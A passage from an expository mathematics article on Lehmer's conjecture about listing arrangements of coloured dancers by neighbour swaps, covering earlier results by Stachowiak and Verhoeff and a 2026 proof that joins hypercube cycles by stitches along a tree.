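If a row has two single dancers and one even colour, there is no fourth colour to add, and the row has only the path. Let 2k dancers wear colour 0 and the single dancers be 1 and 2. To find a path, we sort the arrangements by the number of 0s to the right of both single dancers. Lemma 2 of Stachowiak's paper uses the same lists, which for k = 1 are as follows.

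| 0s to the right of both single dancers | Arrangements, in the order of the path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1002, 0102, 0012, 0021, 0201, 2001 |
| 1 | 2010, 0210, 0120, 1020 |
| 2 | 1200, 2100 |

Within a list, the single dancer further to the right stays in place while the other approaches through the 0s. When they meet, they swap places, and the one now on the left moves to the left end. One swap then moves the dancer on the right one place inwards, and the next list runs in the opposite direction. The same rule works for every k, giving a path from 10…02 to 210…0.

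No route through all the arrangements forms a cycle. To prove this, divide the arrangements into half A, in which 1 stands before 2, and half B, in which 2 stands before 1. The only way to move between the halves is to swap dancers 1 and 2 when they stand side by side. They can do so with 0, 1, 2, … or 2k of the 0s to their left, so there are exactly 2k + 1 crossings between A and B.

We now count how many a cycle would need. At the A end of a crossing, 1 is directly before 2, and every 0 to their right forms one inversion with each of them. The number of inversions is therefore twice the number of those 0s, so every crossing meets A at an even arrangement.

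If we recolour dancer 2 as a second 1, half A becomes the set of all arrangements of signature (2k,2). Each arrangement keeps the same number of inversions, because 1 before 2 was not an inversion. Signature (2k,2) has k + 1 stutters, since the pair 11 can occupy any of the k + 1 dominoes. Half A therefore contains k + 1 more even arrangements than odd ones.

A Hamiltonian cycle would visit A in one or more separate stretches, each with a crossing at both ends. Each stretch would begin and end at an even arrangement and alternate between even and odd, so it would contain one more even arrangement than odd ones. A has k + 1 more even arrangements than odd ones, so the cycle would need k + 1 stretches and therefore 2k + 2 crossings, but only 2k + 1 exist.

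For k = 1, half A consists of 0012, 0102, 0120, 1002, 1020 and 1200. Four of these are even and two, 0102 and 1020, are odd, so a cycle would have to visit A in two stretches and cross four times. Only three crossings are available:

0012 – 0021, 0120 – 0210, 1200 – 2100.

Stachowiak excluded the cycle in Lemma 12 of the 1992 paper, and the count given here is from Verhoeff's 2026 proof. In 2017 Verhoeff gave a shorter reason, that the number of crossings is odd while a cycle must cross an even number of times. That isn't enough, because a cycle doesn't have to use every crossing. For example, two triangles joined corner to corner by three links have a Hamiltonian cycle that uses only two of the links, going round one triangle, crossing, going round the other and crossing back. For (2k,1,1), a cycle that used 2k of the 2k + 1 crossings would meet the even-number condition, and only the surplus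 in A rules it out.

A path can use one crossing fewer than a cycle because it can start inside a stretch instead of crossing into it. The path in the table visits A in two stretches, first 1002, 0102, 0012 and then 0120, 1020, 1200. It starts inside A, so its first stretch needs a crossing only at the end, and the path uses all three of the graph's crossings.

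## What was known for all other rows before 2026

Rows with at most one odd colour have stutters, so a Lehmer walk usually needs detours. By Verhoeff's reduction, it is enough to find a Hamiltonian path or cycle of the non-stutter graph N(S). In 2017 Verhoeff found one for every row with two colours, but for three or more colours could only cover the non-stutters with several separate cycles. Nobody had a complete method for joining these cycles until 2026.

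### Two colours

For a two-colour row, N(S) can have a Hamiltonian cycle only if both colours are even. If colour 0 is odd, the last 0 in 0…01…1 shares a domino with the first 1, as in 00|01|1, so this arrangement is a non-stutter with only one link, and no Hamiltonian cycle can pass through it. If colour 1 is odd, the same is true of 1…10…0. If both colours are even, these two dead ends are stutters, so they are not in N(S).

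Verhoeff proved that a cycle exists whenever both colours have an even number of dancers, and that every other two-colour row has a Hamiltonian path. The proof uses induction on the total number of dancers, with separate cases for both counts even, one odd, and both odd.

When both colours are even, we sort the non-stutters by the colour of the last dancer. Taking that dancer away leaves a shorter row with one odd colour, and the shorter arrangement is a stutter exactly when the longer one is. For signature (2,2), the shorter rows are (2,1) and (1,2):

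- (2,1) has the arrangements 001, 010 and 100. The first is a stutter, which leaves the path 010 – 100. With a 1 added at the end, it becomes 0101 – 1001.
- (1,2) has the arrangements 011, 101 and 110. The last is a stutter, which leaves the path 011 – 101. With a 0 added at the end, it becomes 0110 – 1010.

Swapping the last two dancers takes 0101 to 0110 and 1001 to 1010. These two swaps join the paths at both ends and give the loop of four from the first example, 0101 → 0110 → 1010 → 1001 → 0101.

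For this to work in longer rows, the ends of the two paths must match. Verhoeff therefore proved a stronger statement, which also fixes the ends. If colour 0 appears an odd number of times and colour 1 an even number, there is a path from 0…01…1 to 1…10…01, which has a single 1 at the right end. For signature (3,2), these ends are 00011 and 10001.

The case of one odd colour also uses the last dancer. Suppose again that colour 0 is the odd one. If the last dancer wears 1, the others form a row with two odd colours, which has no stutters and has a Hamiltonian path. If the last dancer wears 0, the others form a row with two even colours, whose non-stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle. Gluing works for a path and a cycle just as it does for two cycles. For (3,2), the two parts are

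- ending in 1: the path 00011 – 00101 – 01001 – 10001
- ending in 0: the loop 01010 – 01100 – 10100 – 10010 – 01010

The link 01001–10001 of the path is parallel to the link 01010–10010 of the loop. Exchanging them for the crossing links gives a path through all eight non-stutters:

00011 → 00101 → 01001 → 01010 → 01100 → 10100 → 10010 → 10001.

This path has the prescribed ends, so we can use it for signature (4,2). We add a 0 to each of its arrangements, and a 1 to each non-stutter of (4,1). Joining the two paths at their ends produces a cycle of all twelve non-stutters:

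100001 → 010001 → 001001 → 000101 → 000110 → 001010 → 010010 → 010100 → 011000 → 101000 → 100100 → 100010 → 100001.

Each gluing requires a particular link to lie on a cycle from an earlier stage. It always does, because a path that starts at a dead end must use that arrangement's only link, and when two such paths combine into a cycle, both first links remain on it. In the cycle for (4,2), these links are 100001–010001 and 000110–001010. The next step, to signature (5,2), removes the first. In the same step, the path for (5,1) ends at a dead end, so we also know its last link.

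### When both colours are odd

Verhoeff's new proof for two odd colours fits into the same induction. Like the 1984 proof by Eades, Hickey and Read, it divides the arrangements into three groups, but it uses the last two dancers instead of the first two. Shorter paths go through the groups ending in 11 and in 00. The third group lies between them and contains the arrangements ending in 01 or 10, which form two copies of a row with two even colours, including its stutters.

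As before, the route can step out to a stutter in one copy and return in the other, so it needs no detour. For three dancers in each colour, this gives a cycle of the twelve arrangements that end in 01 or 10:

010101 → 001101 → 001110 → 010110 → 011010 → 011001 → 101001 → 110001 → 110010 → 101010 → 100110 → 100101 → 010101.

The second and third arrangements are the two copies of the stutter 0011, and the eighth and ninth are the two copies of 1100.

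This cycle doesn't yet solve the problem. The path through the group ending in 11 finishes at 100011, from which one swap leads to 100101. The path through the group ending in 00 starts at 011100, one swap from 011010. So we need a path through the middle group from 100101 to 011010. Cutting the cycle open at one link would give such a path only if these two arrangements were next to each other on it, and they aren't. We have to take the middle group apart and put it together differently:

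100101 → 010101 → 001101 → 001110 → 010110 → 100110 → 101010 → 110010 → 110001 → 101001 → 011001 → 011010.

In longer rows, Verhoeff sorts the middle group by two more dancers, which produces four copies of a shorter row with two odd colours. A repeating pattern weaves the paths through these copies into one route with the required ends. The other arrangements form pairs of copies with two even colours, and each pair becomes one cycle as just described. The route has a link parallel to one on each cycle, so gluing the cycles to it completes the path.

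With all three cases proved, Lehmer's conjecture was settled for two colours. When one colour is odd, though, the constructed path may give more detours than necessary. For (3,2), its ends are not next to separate stutters that could extend the path, so attaching 00110 and 11000 takes two detours. A different path through the same non-stutters finishes beside 11000 and needs only one:

00011 → 00101 → 01001 → 10001 → 10010 → 01010 → 00110 → 01010 → 01100 → 10100 → 11000.

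### Separate cycles for three or more colours

Verhoeff proved that if there are at least three colours and at most one odd colour, a set of separate cycles can visit every non-stutter exactly once. If all the colours are even, the proof sorts the arrangements by their last domino.

If the last domino is a double, the other dancers form a shorter row in which every colour is still even. We can use the cycles that the induction already gives for that row's non-stutters, or the two-colour theorem if only two colours remain. If the last domino is mixed, the other dancers form a row with exactly two odd colours, which has no stutters, so Stachowiak's theorem gives a Hamiltonian path. The domino can stand either way round, so we have two copies of this path. We follow one copy, swap the last two dancers, follow the other copy back, and swap those two dancers again to close a cycle.

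Signature (2,2,2) gives six cycles:

| Last domino | Signature of the other four dancers | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 11 or 22 | (2,2) | three of length 4 |
| 01 or 10; 02 or 20; 12 or 21 | (2,1,1), in two copies | three of length 24 |

Together they visit 12 + 72 = 84 arrangements, which are all the non-stutters. The row (2,1,1) has no Hamiltonian cycle, but the construction only needs its path.

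Verhoeff's six cycles have 16 pairs of parallel links. Joining the cycles takes five gluings, which we can find by hand for this signature. Suppose each cycle of length 24 uses the path for (2,1,1) given earlier, with its colours renamed. The loop of arrangements ending in 00 contains the link 122100–212100. Swapping the fourth and fifth dancers in both arrangements gives the link 122010–212010. Without the last two dancers, this link is 1220–2120, the first step of the renamed path, so it lies on the cycle for the endings 01 and 10. Gluing the loop to that cycle produces a cycle of length 28.

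Another suitable link on the same loop, 211200–121200, joins it to the cycle for 02 and 20. Two similar links on the loop ending in 11 connect it to the cycle for 01 and 10 and to the cycle for 12 and 21. A fifth gluing attaches the loop ending in 22 to the cycle for 02 and 20. No link is removed twice, so the result is one cycle through all 84 non-stutters.

When exactly one colour is odd, we sort by the last dancer instead. If that dancer wears the odd colour, all the colours in the shorter row are even, and we already have cycles for its non-stutters. If the last dancer wears an even colour, the shorter row has two odd colours, and Stachowiak's theorem usually gives a cycle. The exception occurs when the whole row has signature (2k,2,1), because the shorter row can then have signature (2k,1,1), which has only a path.

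For this family Verhoeff joined the troublesome path to a path through another part. In signature (2,2,1), the arrangements ending in 1 have a path from 12001 to 02101, and those ending in 0 have a path from 12010 to 02110. One swap joins each end of the first path to the corresponding end of the second, which gives a cycle of 24. The arrangements ending in 2 form the familiar loop of four with a 2 added. If the first path runs

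12001 → 21001 → 20101 → 20011 → 02011 → 00211 → 00121 → 01021 → 10021 → 10201 → 01201 → 02101,

its link 01021–10021 is parallel to the loop's link 01012–10012. One gluing then completes a cycle of all 28 non-stutters.

For (2k,2,1) in general, Verhoeff sketched a single cycle in 2017 but did not spell out the final gluing.

### Why the cycles were hard to join

The number of cycles grows quickly. For signature (2,2,2,2), each of the four double endings leaves a row of signature (2,2,2), which has six cycles, and each of the six kinds of mixed ending adds one more. The 2,496 non-stutters therefore form 30 cycles: twelve of length 4, twelve of length 24 and six of length 360.

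Verhoeff found many parallel links on these cycles experimentally, but a proof must show that suitable ones exist for every signature. An induction would have to control the links at every stage, including those in the parts that come from Stachowiak's theorem. Rows with three or more colours have no dead ends, which would otherwise provide these links automatically.

Extending Stachowiak's construction directly fails for a different reason, which is that there is no suitable base to start from. The base to which it adds colours must have a Hamiltonian path and an even number of arrangements. If the whole row has at most one odd colour, so does any base chosen from it. Such a base has a Hamiltonian path only if its graph is a line, and then it has an odd number of arrangements, as (2,1) has three.

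Stachowiak's method works with line-ups that satisfy rules of the form "a comes before b". We might try to apply it to the non-stutters alone, since equally many are even and odd, but such rules would have to define them. For (2,2) they do, because the first dancer in each colour must stand before the second dancer in either colour. *Neighbour-swap Graphs* (Bellaard, 2019) uses the same kind of rule, with 1 and 2 both before 3 and 4, to produce a loop of four that is not the complete neighbour-swap graph of any row of coloured dancers.

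Signature (3,2) already breaks the pattern. If the dancers in each colour are numbered from left to right, the only rule that all eight non-stutters obey, besides the order within each colour, is that the first 0 comes before the second 1. The stutter 00110 also obeys it, so no set of such rules can include all eight non-stutters and exclude 00110. Verhoeff noted in 2017 that this prevents Stachowiak's method from carrying over, and suggested that some other structure might replace the rules.

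### Student work on the problem

Several students worked on parts of the problem. In a bachelor's project at Eindhoven in 2013, E. J. van Duijnhoven constructed a cycle for the family (2k,2,1). According to Verhoeff, this construction did not use induction. Van Heck's bachelor's thesis at the same university, *An alternative method and implementation for the generation of a Hamiltonian path* (2016), returned to rows with two colours. Smerdu's master's thesis at Ljubljana, *Hamiltonian cycles in neighbor-swap graphs* (2019), dealt with repeated colours and Lehmer paths. Opperman's program later reused some of Smerdu's code.

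Max Opperman tried to prove the whole conjecture in a master's thesis at Eindhoven, *Proving Lehmer's conjecture*, dated December 2024. Opperman planned to join the separate cycles from Verhoeff's theorem. The documentation for Opperman's program, *core.helper_operations package*, describes an order for the parts based on their last dancers. For rows with only even colours, the order begins 00, 01 or 10, 11, 12 or 21, 22. Separate functions generate the links between successive parts, with different rules for no, one and two odd colours.

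Another, "naive" option is to search the cycles themselves for parallel links. A successful search gives a valid route for one signature but doesn't prove that the search will succeed for all other signatures. A general proof needs formulas for links that are certain to lie on the cycles.

According to the documentation page *core package*, besides the cases in Verhoeff's theorem, the program builds its own cycles for rows with two odd colours and has special procedures for signatures such as (2k,1,1,1) and (2k,2,1,1). Stachowiak had already proved that these rows have cycles. Building them again gives some control over their links, but it also adds cases in which the required links must be present.

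Verhoeff found that the thesis does not establish all the links its gluings use. One step treats a required link as the one that a later part guarantees, but the two are different. If we remove the last two dancers, the arrangements on the required link end in an even colour, while those on the guaranteed link end in an odd colour. The proof therefore doesn't show that the required link is on the cycle, and the gluing cannot proceed without that link.

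Opperman's program page says that the project proves both Lehmer's conjecture and Verhoeff's version. It also reports errors for signatures (2,2,1,1,1) and (3,3,3,2), caused by incorrect links between the cycles. Both signatures have three odd colours, so Stachowiak's theorem had already settled them in 1992, and the errors are no evidence against Lehmer's conjecture. They do affect how the program builds larger rows, because it builds cycles for rows with two odd colours by combining smaller rows with three. For example, removing a dancer in the most common colour from (4,3,3,2) leaves (3,3,3,2).

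Verhoeff used no result from the thesis in the 2026 proof and knew of no earlier refereed proof of the full conjecture. The status of each case before the 2026 proof was as follows.

| Rows | What was known | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| All colours different, at least three dancers | A cycle without detours | Bell ringers, seventeenth century; Trotter and Johnson, 1962–63 |
| Two colours, both odd | A path without detours | Eades, Hickey and Read, 1984 |
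| Three or more colours, at least two odd, except (2k,1,1) | A cycle without detours | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| (2k,1,1) | A path without detours, but no cycle | Stachowiak, 1992 |
| Two colours, exactly one odd | A path through the non-stutters, but no cycle | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Two colours, both even | A cycle through the non-stutters | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Three or more colours, at most one odd | **Open in general:** separate cycles cover the non-stutters; constructions of a single cycle for (2k,2,1) | Verhoeff, 2017, for the separate cycles; van Duijnhoven, 2013, and a sketch by Verhoeff, 2017, for (2k,2,1) |

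## How pairing the positions sorts the arrangements into hypercubes

The 2026 proof replaces the separate cycles of 2017 with much smaller pieces, in which we can list every link. We find these pieces by fixing which two colours each domino holds and varying only the order of the two. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed this way of looking at the rows.

### Fixing the colours in each domino

Verhoeff explains the idea with a row of eight dancers, 01331022, whose signature is (2,2,2,2). Its dominoes are 01|33|10|22, two of them mixed and two of them doubles. If every domino keeps its two colours, only the mixed ones can change their appearance, and each has two possible orders. That gives four arrangements:

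01331022, 10331022, 01330122, 10330122.

Verhoeff calls what they have in common their skeleton. We write it as 01|33|01|22, with the lower-numbered colour first in every domino. If the row has odd length, the skeleton also determines the colour of the unpaired dancer at the end, because the signature fixes how many dancers have each colour.

Flipping a mixed domino means swapping its two dancers. Flips link the four arrangements in a loop:

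01331022 → 10331022 → 10330122 → 01330122 → 01331022.

For any skeleton with r mixed dominoes, we can give each mixed domino a digit, 0 if the lower-numbered colour is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The arrangements with this skeleton then correspond to the 2ʳ strings of r binary digits, and flipping a domino changes its digit. The network of these strings, with a link between any two that differ in a single digit, is the r-dimensional hypercube, with one direction for each mixed domino. In dimension two it is a square, in dimension three it is the corners and edges of an ordinary cube, and in dimension four it has 16 points with four links each.

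A stutter has no mixed dominoes, so it is a hypercube of dimension zero, a single point. For signature (2,2), the skeleton 01|01 gives the loop of four arrangements from the first example, while 00|11 and 11|00 give the two stutters.

Ruskey pairs even arrangements with odd ones by flipping the leftmost mixed domino. Both members of a pair therefore lie in the same hypercube, and only the single points remain unpaired.

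### Swaps inside a domino and swaps across two

Besides flips, the neighbour-swap graph has swaps across two dominoes, which exchange positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. These swaps always change the skeleton, which flips leave unchanged. Suppose the two dominoes are ab|cd. Swapping b and c, which must be different colours, gives ac|bd. The left domino now holds a and c instead of a and b, so its contents have changed, whatever colour a is. Every such swap therefore leads to a different hypercube.

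The colour changes at five places along 01331022, which gives it five links. Two are flips and stay in the square. The other three lead to three different cubes:

| Positions swapped | New arrangement | Its skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 03131022 | 03\|13\|01\|22 |
| 3 and 4 | 01313022 | 01\|13\|03\|22 |
| 5 and 6 | 01331202 | 01\|33\|12\|02 |

If every colour appears an even number of times, each detour of a Lehmer walk to a stutter starts from a square, because a swap that changes a stutter splits exactly two doubles.

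### Why dimension one does not occur

A hypercube of dimension one would be a nuisance, because it consists of two arrangements and a single link, and no cycle fits inside it. A count of the dancers in one colour rules it out when every colour is even. The dancers in colour c stand either in doubles, two at a time, or in mixed dominoes, one at a time. Hence

k_c = 2 × (number of doubles in colour c) + (number of mixed dominoes containing c).

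If k_c is even, colour c appears in an even number of mixed dominoes. A skeleton cannot have only one mixed domino, because if that domino held colours 0 and 1, for instance, colour 0 would appear in exactly one mixed domino.

When every colour appears an even number of times, the non-stutters therefore form hypercubes of dimension two or more, all of which have Hamiltonian cycles. The argument fails if a colour appears an odd number of times. For signature (2,1), for example, the arrangements 010 and 100 form a hypercube of dimension one, which has no Hamiltonian cycle.

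If there are only two colours and each appears an even number of times, every hypercube has even dimension, because each mixed domino contains one of each colour and so the number of mixed dominoes must be even. For example, the 15 arrangements with signature (4,2) form three squares, with skeletons 00|01|01, 01|00|01 and 01|01|00, and three stutters.

### The 90 arrangements of (2,2,2)

Six dancers in three colours form three dominoes. Each colour either fills one double or appears in two mixed dominoes, so there are few possibilities.

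If no domino is a double, each colour appears in two dominoes, so the dominoes are 01, 02 and 12, in any of six orders. If exactly one domino is a double, it can have any of three colours and stand in any of three places, and the other two dominoes each hold both remaining colours, which gives nine skeletons. Two doubles would use up two colours and force the last domino to be a double as well, so the only other skeletons are the six stutters.

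| Contents of the dominoes | Dimension | Hypercubes | Arrangements in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, 02 and 12 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| One double, two mixed dominoes with the other two colours | 2 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Three doubles | 0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| All | | 21 | | 90 |

The 180 links divide in a similar way. Each cube has 12 links and each square has four, so 72 + 36 = 108 links are flips. The other 72 join different hypercubes. Of these, 12 lead to stutters, two to each, and the remaining 60 are available for joining the cubes and squares to one another.

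Signature (2,2,2,2), to which 01331022 belongs, has 24 stutters, 72 squares, 96 cubes and 90 four-dimensional hypercubes. Together they contain 24 + 288 + 768 + 1,440 = 2,520 arrangements.

This leaves more pieces to join than the 2017 cycles did. The non-stutters of (2,2,2) now form 15 pieces instead of six, and those of (2,2,2,2) form 258 instead of 30. But the new pieces all have a standard shape, which depends only on the number of mixed dominoes, and we can choose the cycle inside each one to suit the joining.

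### A cycle that uses every rung

A Hamiltonian cycle of a square uses all four links, so it must include the ones needed for gluing. A hypercube of dimension r has r × 2ʳ⁻¹ links, and a Hamiltonian cycle uses 2ʳ of them, which is two thirds in a cube but only a fifth in dimension ten. The proof therefore needs a cycle with many links in known places.

Verhoeff takes these links from the rightmost mixed domino. A link that flips this domino is a rung. Every arrangement in the hypercube is an end of exactly one rung, so there are 2ʳ⁻¹ of them. The cube with skeleton 01|02|12, for example, has four:

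010212–010221, 012012–012021, 100212–100221 and 102012–102021.

The binary reflected Gray code is a well-known cycle that uses every rung. It lists all strings of r binary digits so that each differs from the next in one digit, and it bears the name of the physicist Frank Gray. In *Gray Codes in Music Theory*, Vaccaro (2020) assigns a musical note to each digit, so that the code becomes a progression through all possible chords in which one note enters or leaves at every step. For three digits, the cycle is

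000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100 → 000.

The last digit changes at every second step. If we let the digits stand for the three dominoes of 01|02|12, those steps are the four rungs:

010212 → 010221 → 012021 → 012012 → 102012 → 102021 → 100221 → 100212 → 010212.

Some of the joins in the proof also need a link that is not a rung. The cycle above misses, for instance, the link 010212–012012, which flips the middle domino. Verhoeff therefore proves the more flexible statement that, given a direction in a hypercube of dimension two or more and any one link in another direction, there is a Hamiltonian cycle containing that link and all the links in the given direction.

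In a square, the loop of four will do. For larger r, we split the hypercube into two levels according to the digit for the chosen direction. Each level is a copy of a hypercube of dimension r − 1, and the two copies of a point are linked. Suppose the extra link joins u₀ to u₁ on level 0. By the same statement for dimension r − 1, the smaller hypercube has a Hamiltonian cycle u₀, u₁, u₂, … that contains the link u₀–u₁. We follow this cycle and change level at every point:

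(u₀,1) → (u₀,0) → (u₁,0) → (u₁,1) → (u₂,1) → (u₂,0) → …

The walk uses the link between the levels at every uₜ, so it contains all the links in the chosen direction. It moves from u₀ to u₁ on level 0, as required, then from u₁ to u₂ on level 1, and continues to alternate between the levels. Since the smaller cycle has an even number of points, the last move brings the walk back to u₀ on level 1, where it began.

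For the cube 01|02|12, with the last domino as the chosen direction and 010212–012012 as the extra link, the result is

010221 → 010212 → 012012 → 012021 → 102021 → 102012 → 100212 → 100221 → 010221.

Verhoeff calls this a boustrophedon cycle, after the ancient style of writing in which alternate lines run in opposite directions, as an ox ploughs a field.

A cube has only two Hamiltonian cycles that contain all four rungs, the Gray code and the one just given, and each of the other eight links lies on exactly one of them. We therefore can't always require two extra links. For example, no Hamiltonian cycle contains all the rungs and both 010212–012012 and 010221–012021, because these two links form a closed loop with two of the rungs and leave out the rest of the cube. A plan for joining the hypercubes has to work with the single extra link that the statement guarantees.

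### Stitches between hypercubes

To glue the cycles of two hypercubes, we need a link in each and two swaps that cross between them. Verhoeff calls the resulting loop of four a stitch. It combines a swap across two dominoes with the flip of a mixed domino elsewhere in the row. The square 01|33|01|22 and the cube 01|33|12|02, for example, have the stitch

01331022 → 10331022 → 10331202 → 01331202 → 01331022.

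The steps of this stitch alternate between flipping the leftmost domino and swapping positions 5 and 6, counting from 0. The domino that flips stays mixed throughout, so a stitch never passes through a stutter. If the square's cycle contains the edge 01331022–10331022 and the cube's cycle contains the edge 01331202–10331202, we can glue the two cycles together at these edges.

The flip and the crossing swap must not share a position. When they involve four separate positions, we can make them in either order and get the same arrangement, so the loop closes after four steps. The third domino of 01331022 shares position 5 with the crossing swap, which exchanges positions 5 and 6. Without the flip, the swap gives 01331202, in the cube 01|33|12|02. Flipping the domino first gives 01330122, and the same swap then moves a dancer in colour 1 instead of colour 0, giving 01330212, in the cube 01|33|02|12.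 The two crossings end in different hypercubes, so there is no parallel link to glue.

Two overlapping swaps can form a longer loop. If three neighbouring dancers wear different colours, alternately swapping the left pair and the right pair restores their order after six steps, as in the cycle for three dancers. If two of the three wear the same colour, one of the swaps soon has no effect.

The stitch in Verhoeff's example flips the leftmost domino, which is not the rung direction of either hypercube. The square's loop contains the required link anyway, but in the cube we have to ask for it as the extra link of a boustrophedon cycle. Other stitches use rungs on both sides. For signature (4,2), the stitch

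001001 → 001010 → 010010 → 010001 → 001001

joins rungs of the squares 00|01|01 and 01|00|01. A stitch of this kind makes no extra demand on the cycles, which already contain every rung.

### Older versions of these ideas

Mathematicians had studied these ideas long before 2026. The flips of the dominoes generate a group, a collection of rearrangements that we can combine and undo without leaving the collection. A row of four dominoes has 16 combinations of flips. The arrangements these combinations reach from a given starting arrangement form its orbit, and the orbits are exactly the hypercubes.

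By a standard theorem, which Vaccaro also proves, the size of an orbit is the size of the group divided by the number of group members that leave the starting arrangement unchanged. For 01331022, the four combinations that flip only doubles change nothing, so the orbit has 16/4 = 4 arrangements. All 16 combinations leave a stutter unchanged, so its orbit has only one arrangement.

The method of splitting a graph into such parts and gluing their cycles is also older. John Conway, Neil Sloane and Allan Wilks used it in *Gray Codes for Reflection Groups* (1989). A reflection group consists of the movements of space made by combining reflections in a set of mirrors. Neighbour swaps are reflections of this kind, because exchanging two coordinates of a point reflects it in a mirror.

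Vaccaro presents an argument for dancers in different colours that first sets aside the swap of the last two positions. The remaining swaps never move the last dancer, so they divide the arrangements into parts according to who stands last. Each part gets a copy of the same cycle. To attach a new part, we use the loop of four arrangements formed by the swap of the last two positions and another swap that doesn't touch them, as in a stitch. The earlier example with four different dancers used this method when the cycle of arrangements ending in 3 absorbed the cycle of those ending in 2. The same method, with flips instead of overlapping neighbour swaps, produces Hamiltonian cycles of hypercubes, and Vaccaro uses it to build the cycles for dimensions three and four.

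The 1989 theorem is stated for any set of reflections that generates a finite group. Alspach (2014), in *Hamilton paths in Cayley graphs on Coxeter groups*, points out that the proof covers only a suitable set of reflections for each group. The proof does cover neighbour swaps, so the gap doesn't affect rows of dancers.

Verhoeff traces the boustrophedon cycle to a construction for products in the same 1989 paper, and to a 2017 lemma for combining two copies of a cycle. A product of two networks has a point for every pair made of one point from each network, and each step changes one member of the pair. In *Hamiltonian Cycles in Simplicial and Supersolvable Hyperplane Arrangements*, Körber, Schnieders and colleagues (2025) write out the cycle, which goes through the second network from end to end, takes one step in the first, goes back through the second, and continues in this way. When the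 second network is a single link, this is the walk between two levels described above.

Körber and colleagues also extend the 1989 method to a wider family of networks. Some of the parts in these networks need several loops of four that don't interfere with one another. There are plenty available, with at least six separate loops between two such neighbouring parts when the dimension of the space is six or more. Coloured rows can have far fewer. In Verhoeff's example, the two crossing swaps are the only links between the square and the cube, so there is only one loop of four between them.

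The parts also differ in size when colours repeat. When six dancers wear six different colours, every domino is mixed, and the 720 arrangements form 90 cubes of eight. With signature (2,2,2), the same flips produce cubes, squares and single points. We therefore cannot put a copy of one cycle in every part, as in the 1989 argument, and the final cycle has to avoid the single points.

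## Joining the hypercubes when every colour is worn an even number of times

If every colour has an even number of dancers, the hypercubes of non-stutters all have Hamiltonian cycles, and stitches can join these cycles. We still have to choose stitches that connect all the hypercubes without any two stitches needing the same link.

Claude Opus 5.5's second idea was to choose single swaps between hypercubes, with no arrangement in more than one swap, and then turn these swaps into stitches.

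### Gluing along a tree

The hypercubes and the chosen stitches should form a tree, with each hypercube as a dot and each stitch as a line between two dots. The lines of a tree connect all the dots and form no closed loop. A tree with h dots has h − 1 lines, so the 15 squares and cubes of signature (2,2,2) need 14 stitches.

Suppose that the stitches form a tree, that no two of them use the same link inside a hypercube, and that the cycle in each hypercube contains all the links its stitches use. If we exchange all these links for the swaps that cross between the hypercubes, we get a single Hamiltonian cycle. To prove this, we make the exchanges one at a time, in any order. Before each exchange, the two hypercubes it joins are on separate cycles, because the only path between them in the tree is that stitch. The exchange merges these two cycles and removes only the stitch's own two links,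 so the links used by later stitches remain. After h − 1 exchanges, there is one cycle left.

A stitch that closed a loop in the drawing would have both its links on the same cycle. Exchanging those links could cut the cycle in two, as undoing a gluing does.

Mathematicians have also solved other listing problems by finding separate cycles and then a tree of gluings. Mütze (2023), in *On Hamilton cycles in graphs defined by intersecting set systems*, explains how this settled the middle levels conjecture, which Knuth rated 49 out of 50 for difficulty. The problem is to list all strings of 2k + 1 binary digits that contain k or k + 1 ones, changing one digit at a time. The network linking strings that differ in one digit has no loops of four, so Gregor, Mütze and Nummenpalo (2017), in *A Short Proof of the Middle Levels Theorem*, glue with loops of six. Such a loop takes two links from one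 cycle and one from another, and they have to check that the pairs of links taken from the same cycle don't interleave. Verhoeff's proof doesn't need this check because a stitch takes only one link from each cycle.

In the 1989 method for dancers in different colours, the gluings are chosen during the construction. Kriloff and Lay's version, in *Hamiltonian Cycles in Cayley Graphs of Imprimitive Complex Reflection Groups* (2013), uses a fixed swap to get from the cycle built so far to each new part. Of any two successive steps inside a part, at least one must commute with that swap, meaning that the step and the swap give the same result in either order. A suitable link then always lies next to the point where the crossing starts. Verhoeff instead specifies all the stitches before the gluing begins.

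### Swaps that share no arrangement

Lemma 18 of Verhoeff's 2026 paper is about rows of even length, whatever the number of dancers in each colour. In every such row, we can choose a set of swaps across dominoes with two properties:

- no arrangement belongs to two of the chosen swaps;
- if we draw each swap as a line between two hypercubes, the lines form a tree on all the hypercubes, including the stutters as single points.

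Signature (2,2) has one square and two stutters. The swaps 0011–0101 and 1100–1010 connect these three hypercubes and involve four different arrangements. The other two arrangements, 0110 and 1001, are free, meaning that they belong to none of the chosen swaps.

A single swap can't glue two cycles, because gluing needs two crossing links. We get the second one by adding a mixed domino at the right end of the row. Signature (3,1), for example, has the hypercubes 00|01 and 01|00, and the swap 0010–0100 connects them. If we append two more dancers in colours 0 and 1, in either order, we get the stitch already shown for signature (4,2),

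001001 → 001010 → 010010 → 010001 → 001001.

Its first and third steps are rungs, and the other two are copies of the swap we started from.

The chosen swaps must not share an arrangement, because each arrangement of the shorter row produces exactly one rung, which joins the two ways of appending the new domino. If 0010 belonged to two swaps, two stitches would need the rung 001001–001010, and the first gluing would remove it.

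### Finding the swaps one domino at a time

Verhoeff proves Lemma 18 by induction on the number of dominoes. A row with one domino or one colour has only one hypercube, so it needs no swaps. For a longer row, we sort the arrangements into blocks by the contents of the last domino. Removing that domino matches the hypercubes of a block with those of a shorter row, for which we already have a tree of swaps. When we put the domino back, the same swaps connect all the hypercubes of the block.

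We connect the blocks by bridges, which are swaps across the last two dominoes. Let a and b be the two lowest-numbered colours in the row, and let c and d be any other colours, with c lower than d. The dots stand for the rest of the row.

| Block | Joined to | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| ad | ab | …b\|da – …d\|ba |
| bd | ab | …a\|db – …d\|ab |
| cd | ad | …a\|cd – …c\|ad |
| aa | ab | …b\|aa – …a\|ba |
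| bb | ab | …a\|bb – …b\|ab |
| dd | ad | …a\|dd – …d\|ad |

The last line applies to every colour other than a and b that at least two dancers wear. Every block except ab has one bridge of its own, which leads either to ab or to a block whose own bridge leads to ab, so the bridges join the blocks into a tree.

Four dancers in colours 0, 1, 2 and 2 show this on a small scale. There are four blocks with one hypercube each, so there is nothing to lift, and three bridges are enough:

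2120–2210, 2021–2201 and 1022–1202.

They involve six of the twelve arrangements. The free ones include 1220, 0221 and 2102, so there is a free arrangement for each colour the last dancer can wear.

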